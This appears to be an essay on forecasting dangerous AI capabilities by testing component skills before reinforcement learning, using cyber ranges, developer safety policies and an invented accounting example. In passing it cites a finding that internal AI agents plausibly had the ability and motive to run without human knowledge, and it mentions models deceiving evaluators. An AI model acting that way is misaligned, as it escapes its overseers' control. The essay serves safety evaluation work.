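Two open-weight models did worse on the range, The Last Ones, than expected from their scores on narrow tasks. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with earlier Anthropic models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels, but it got only as far on the range as Opus 4.5, which was released three months before Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but got less far on the range than the older Sonnet 4.5. The Institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

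GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The Institute could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting the model from a prepared state just past the point where it stalled, as in Qu's handoff curve, could help distinguish these explanations. If the model then made good progress, a single missing skill would be the more likely cause.

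Scores on component tasks have been a poor guide to when capabilities will arrive. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how long a narrow task can be, in human expert time, for the best models to still complete it 80% of the time. The Institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

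The Institute stresses that its curve is not a prediction. Still, anyone who had extended it would have underestimated the next models even on narrow tasks, which don't test whether a model can chain skills together. Pimpale and colleagues forecast hacking scores from release dates and general ability instead of component scores, and their forecasts were also too low.

By May 2026, the narrow tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. But it failed seven of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which tests the skills together, even with up to 100 million tokens.

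A newer version of Mythos Preview soon showed such an improvement. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version, and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Chance could easily explain the difference on The Last Ones. The Institute describes the new version only as a later checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL caused the improvement, or whether the model got better at the component skills or at joining them.

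Experts also underestimated how quickly models would solve the Zero Energy range. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that specialists spent five months building it and that the Institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Narrow tasks that the best models had nearly mastered in the spring could have given little warning of this.

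These comparisons all used models that had already been through much or all of their post-training. None pairs a base model's component scores with the same model's end-to-end results after RL, so they do not directly test whether component skills before RL predict dangerous capabilities afterwards.

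## Should developers test component skills before reinforcement learning?

Developers have good reason to test the component skills of a few long and very dangerous tasks before reinforcement learning, provided they use the results only to trigger precautions. The evidence is too weak for developers to use component scores to decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Anthropic's current policy requires neither such tests nor a forecast of what further training will add, although an earlier version required a forecast.

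### Which models developers test, and when

Developers run most formal tests late in development. *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes common practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum advises developers to test the model they will deploy or one very similar to it. Some developers are experimenting with testing a snapshot (a copy saved during training) thoroughly, then using automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model much. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far, and warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning.

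Developers already test parts of dangerous tasks in what the Forum calls bottleneck assessments. Experts identify an ability that attackers usually lack, such as practical laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. If it can't, the developer has evidence that the risk is low. If the model can supply every ability tested, the developer adds safeguards or simulates a larger part of the attack. The proposal would use similar tests to predict danger in an unfinished model, rather than to rule it out in a nearly finished one.

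The Frontier Model Forum also reports practices closer to the proposal. Some developers run quick tests during training to detect unexpected jumps in ability, and a few have begun dividing hard challenges into component skills or giving partial credit. The Forum presents this work as exploratory and says that it remains difficult to predict a model's final abilities from early snapshots.

OpenAI's framework also calls for tests during development, but the tests of gpt-oss and Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier used models that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already trained.

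Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models, and any internally deployed model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. These rules apply to deployed models, so they would not normally cover a base model before RL.

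Anthropic also tests models that it does not plan to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of these, Model 2, was used heavily inside the company. Outside evaluators can sometimes test unreleased models too. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge, on a small scale. Developers who tested only just before public release would learn of that risk too late.

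### How policies allow for later gains

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a safety buffer equivalent to six times more training compute. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. In the next version, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results.

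Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the increase in training compute that would produce it. Evaluators had to test versions without safety training, fine-tune them at least to follow instructions and use tools, and forecast how results would change before the next round. They also had to leave headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it in the following months. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that estimating such effects is "very difficult given the state of research today".

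The same version required Anthropic to act on measurements taken before RL. If a model required stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would monitor new models during pretraining and pause training on any that became equally capable. Such measurements predict the finished model's capabilities well only if post-training adds about as much to the new model as it did to the old one. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

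Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 calls for evidence about current models and plans for monitoring risks, but has no equivalent of the earlier rules on headroom and forecasts of test results. Under one threshold, however, Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Anthropic is therefore willing to act on an expectation, but about the overall pace of progress rather than what RL will add to a particular model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

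Other companies' written commitments are mostly weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 39%. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse.

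### A test on a harmless task

Developers could first try out component tests on a harmless task, where they can publish the forecast and check it after RL. Suppose a model has to find out why a small company's accounts do not balance and issue a corrected statement. The task has six steps:

1. Find the files for the disputed month.
2. Convert all amounts to one currency.
3. Match payments to invoices.
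4. Find a payment that someone entered twice in different forms.
5. Remove the duplicate and recalculate the balance.
6. Write a statement that passes an automatic check.

The evaluator first lists other ways to complete the task. For instance, a model could avoid the search in step 4 by ignoring the ledger and rebuilding the accounts from bank records. That route needs its own tests, but for simplicity we assume that neither model can rebuild the accounts yet.

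Next, the evaluator tests each step on 200 cases. The prompt names the step and includes the files as they would be after the earlier steps. Some of these files should come from successful runs by models, since a tidy human solution may be easier to continue from than a model's own work.

A second set of runs uses the same starting points, but the prompt does not name the next step, and the model continues for as long as it can. To estimate how reliable the join is, the evaluator divides the share of runs in which the model chooses and completes the next step by its success rate when the prompt names that step. The share of runs in which the model finishes the whole task gives Qu's handoff curve. Finally, the evaluator samples 3,000 attempts at the whole task without help.

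The scores below are invented. They describe two base models that look identical in an end-to-end test:

| Invented measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, each | 95% | 90% |
| Step 4 | 95% | 0.5% |
| Each join between steps | 30% | 90% |
| Whole task without help | 5 of 3,000 | 5 of 3,000 |
| Finishes when given the first three steps | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Finishes when given the first four steps | 8.1% | 66% |
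| Finishes when given the first five steps | 29% | 81% |

Model A can do every step but usually fails to move on to the right one, while Model B moves between steps well but almost never completes step 4, finding the duplicate payment. The handoff curve shows the same difference. Model A improves gradually with more help, and Model B improves suddenly once someone has done step 4 for it. Model B's ability to move on to step 4 is assumed from how well it moves between other steps, because it completes step 4 too rarely for that ability to be measured.

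Multiplying the rates for all six steps and five joins gives a predicted success rate of 0.18% for Model A and 0.17% for Model B. Both predictions are close to the observed five successes in 3,000 attempts (0.17%). A large mismatch would have suggested that failures tend to occur together, that a model had found another way to complete the task, or that the tests were flawed.

### Making and checking the forecast

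A forecast has to assume a training plan. Suppose the developer plans to use RL on many ordinary multi-step tasks, none of them involving accounts. If this training raised Model A's joins to 90% and Model B's to 98% but left their steps unchanged, Model A would complete the task 43% of the time and Model B about 0.3%. If the plan also included practice with accounts, and this raised Model B's success rate on step 4 to 80%, Model B would also complete the task 43% of the time.

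The forecast for Model B under the first plan is fairly robust. One success in 200 tests of step 4 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.8%, but even at that rate Model B would complete the task only 1.5% of the time. Model A's forecast is much less certain because it depends on how much RL improves the joins. If the joins reached a success rate of only 50%, Model A would complete the task 2.3% of the time.

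The evaluator should therefore record a probability before RL starts, such as a 70% chance that Model A will exceed a 10% success rate and a 5% chance that Model B will. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already document their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

After RL, the evaluator can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model exceeded 10% and 0 if it did not. If only Model A exceeded it, the average squared error would be (0.3² + 0.05²)/2, or about 0.05. A forecaster who saw only the end-to-end scores would have no reason to give the two models different probabilities. Their best forecast in this case would be 50% for each, with an average squared error of 0.25.

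Comparing one pair of models would prove little, but repeating the comparison over dozens of harmless tasks and several generations of models would show whether forecasts that use component scores are more accurate than forecasts from whole-task sampling alone. For a dangerous task, the evaluator would test the dangerous steps under tight security and use harmless tasks of similar length and structure to estimate how well the model could link the steps.

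### What early tests could offer

The main benefit of testing before RL is time to prepare. Once RL has made a model dangerous, the model is already worth stealing, and the developer's staff may already be using it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can pose risks before deployment if they can act autonomously or deceive evaluators, or if they would be especially dangerous when stolen by sophisticated attackers. A forecast before RL would let the developer strengthen security first.

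Evaluators may have little time to test component skills before RL. The Forum says a bottleneck assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the Olmo team finished all its post-training in about nine days. If evaluators started writing tests when pretraining ended, RL could be over before they had results. They would need automated tests ready in advance, and could try them on late pretraining snapshots. Writing the steps and starting points is probably most of the work, and evaluators could reuse them for later models.

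Component tests also let developers track progress when every end-to-end score is zero. If the success rate on a task's hardest step rose from 1% to 10% to 40% over three successive base models, the developer would have reason to expect a higher rate from the next one.

The scores can also help a developer decide what to do. Model B lacks one skill, so the developer could keep material that teaches this skill out of later training. That wouldn't help with Model A, which would become more capable through almost any training that taught it to join steps. For Model A, the developer would do better to prepare safeguards and monitor how well it joins steps during RL.

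### Objections and possible answers

Many component skills are common and harmless in themselves. A model that can search files, write code and plan purchases has some of the skills for many crimes, so a test of such skills might raise an alarm about every model. Suppose a developer tests a base model on the components of 100 dangerous tasks, 10 of which the model will be able to do after reinforcement learning. If the model passes all the components for 9 of these 10 tasks, but also for 60 of the other 90, only 9 of the 69 alarms (13%) are correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

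Evaluators can reduce this problem by concentrating on the skills that attackers find hardest to obtain, as bottleneck assessments do, and by testing whether a model can connect steps as well as perform each one. If requiring some success at connecting steps removed 45 of the 60 false alarms and one of the 9 correct ones, 8 of the remaining 23 alarms (35%) would be correct. Most would still be false, so the approach makes sense only if responding to an alarm takes fairly few resources.

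A related difficulty is that the strongest models may pass every component test. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

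Testing harder steps would postpone this problem, and testing whether models can join steps together might still distinguish between models that pass every step. If base models passed those tests too, the component tests would provide no further information, and the developer should then assume that RL could make the model dangerous. Similarly, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model would be treated as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

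Missing routes are more dangerous than saturated tests because they can make a model look safe. Model B could finish the task without finding the duplicate payment if RL taught it to rebuild the accounts from bank records. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that two models with complementary strengths might together overcome bottlenecks that each fails alone. In the invented example, an attacker could let Model B run the task and pass step 4 to Model A. If the handoff caused no extra failures, the pair would succeed 33% of the time without any RL, whereas each model tested separately would succeed only five times in 3,000.

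Evaluators can reduce this risk by continuing to sample attempts at the whole task, reading the successful ones for unexpected methods, and testing combinations of models. Because they may still miss some methods, a low component score should not justify removing a safeguard, though a high score can justify a precaution.

Base models also follow test instructions poorly, so evaluators would need to put solved examples in the prompt or briefly fine-tune the model on unrelated tasks. Some examples should have several steps, so that the model does not learn to stop after one.

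The dependence on RL data is harder to deal with. Model B's forecast rose from 0.3% to 43% when the training plan changed, although its test scores stayed the same. A developer knows its own plan and can calculate a forecast for each version of it, but plans change, and outside evaluators may not know them. If the developer intends to release the weights, the relevant plan is the most harmful one an attacker could afford, since anyone could continue the training after release.

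The strongest alternative is a short trial run of RL. The developer would train a copy of the base model briefly and measure how quickly it improved, which would test whether RL can teach the model to join steps. If a trial on harmless tasks had raised Model A's success rate at joining steps from 30% to 50%, the evaluator would have much better grounds than the initial scores for expecting a large gain.

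A small gain in a trial run may be falsely reassuring, as the image-model experiment suggested. If the trial uses the dangerous task itself, it may also create some of the ability the developer wants to avoid. Component tests could help the developer choose which models and harmless tasks to use in a trial. But where trials are safe and take little compute, they may well predict more than component scores do.

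### What each error costs, and what a forecast can decide

If the forecast misses a real danger, the model goes through RL with weaker security and monitoring than it needs. Someone could steal it, or it could act harmfully inside the company, before a later test revealed the ability. A false alarm costs money, delays work and may keep researchers from using a harmless model. The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a harmful capability worse than testing unnecessarily, so it says developers may err on the side of testing too many models.

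How confident a forecast needs to be depends on the response. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of L when the danger is real, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is greater than

c / L.

Suppose the loss is 20 units. Extra security that costs 1 unit and would prevent the whole loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Cancelling an RL run at a cost of 15 units is worthwhile only if the probability is above 75%. An alarm that is correct 35% of the time would easily justify the security but not the cancellation. The calculation omits harms that nobody can sensibly quantify, which would justify acting at lower probabilities.

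The most natural use of an early forecast is therefore to inform security decisions. The developer could restrict access to the model's weights before RL starts and have monitoring ready before staff begin using the model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Preparing before RL could also protect a model while it is still inside the company, which pausing release does not do.

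A developer could also train in stages, holding back the RL tasks most likely to teach the model a skill it lacks until better protections are in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL tasks on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitoring system, then resumed most of them and kept some paused for manual review. Component scores did not prompt that pause, but a forecast based on them could lead to a similar decision.

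Developers can also use a forecast to decide when to test again. For Model A, the evaluator could repeat the join tests at several points during RL. If the success rate on each step stayed at 95%, success rates of 50%, 70% and 90% on each join would imply success rates of 2.3%, 12% and 43% on the whole task. The evaluator would see the joins improve well before the model completed the task reliably, and the developer could agree in advance to pause RL for a full assessment when the joins reached 70%.

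Developers cannot yet use component scores to set the threshold for a dangerous model, because nobody has shown how scores before RL correspond to success on dangerous tasks afterwards. They could start collecting that evidence by recording forecasts and publishing the results for harmless tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing. Under such a law, auditors could check whether a developer made its forecasts before training and how accurate they were.
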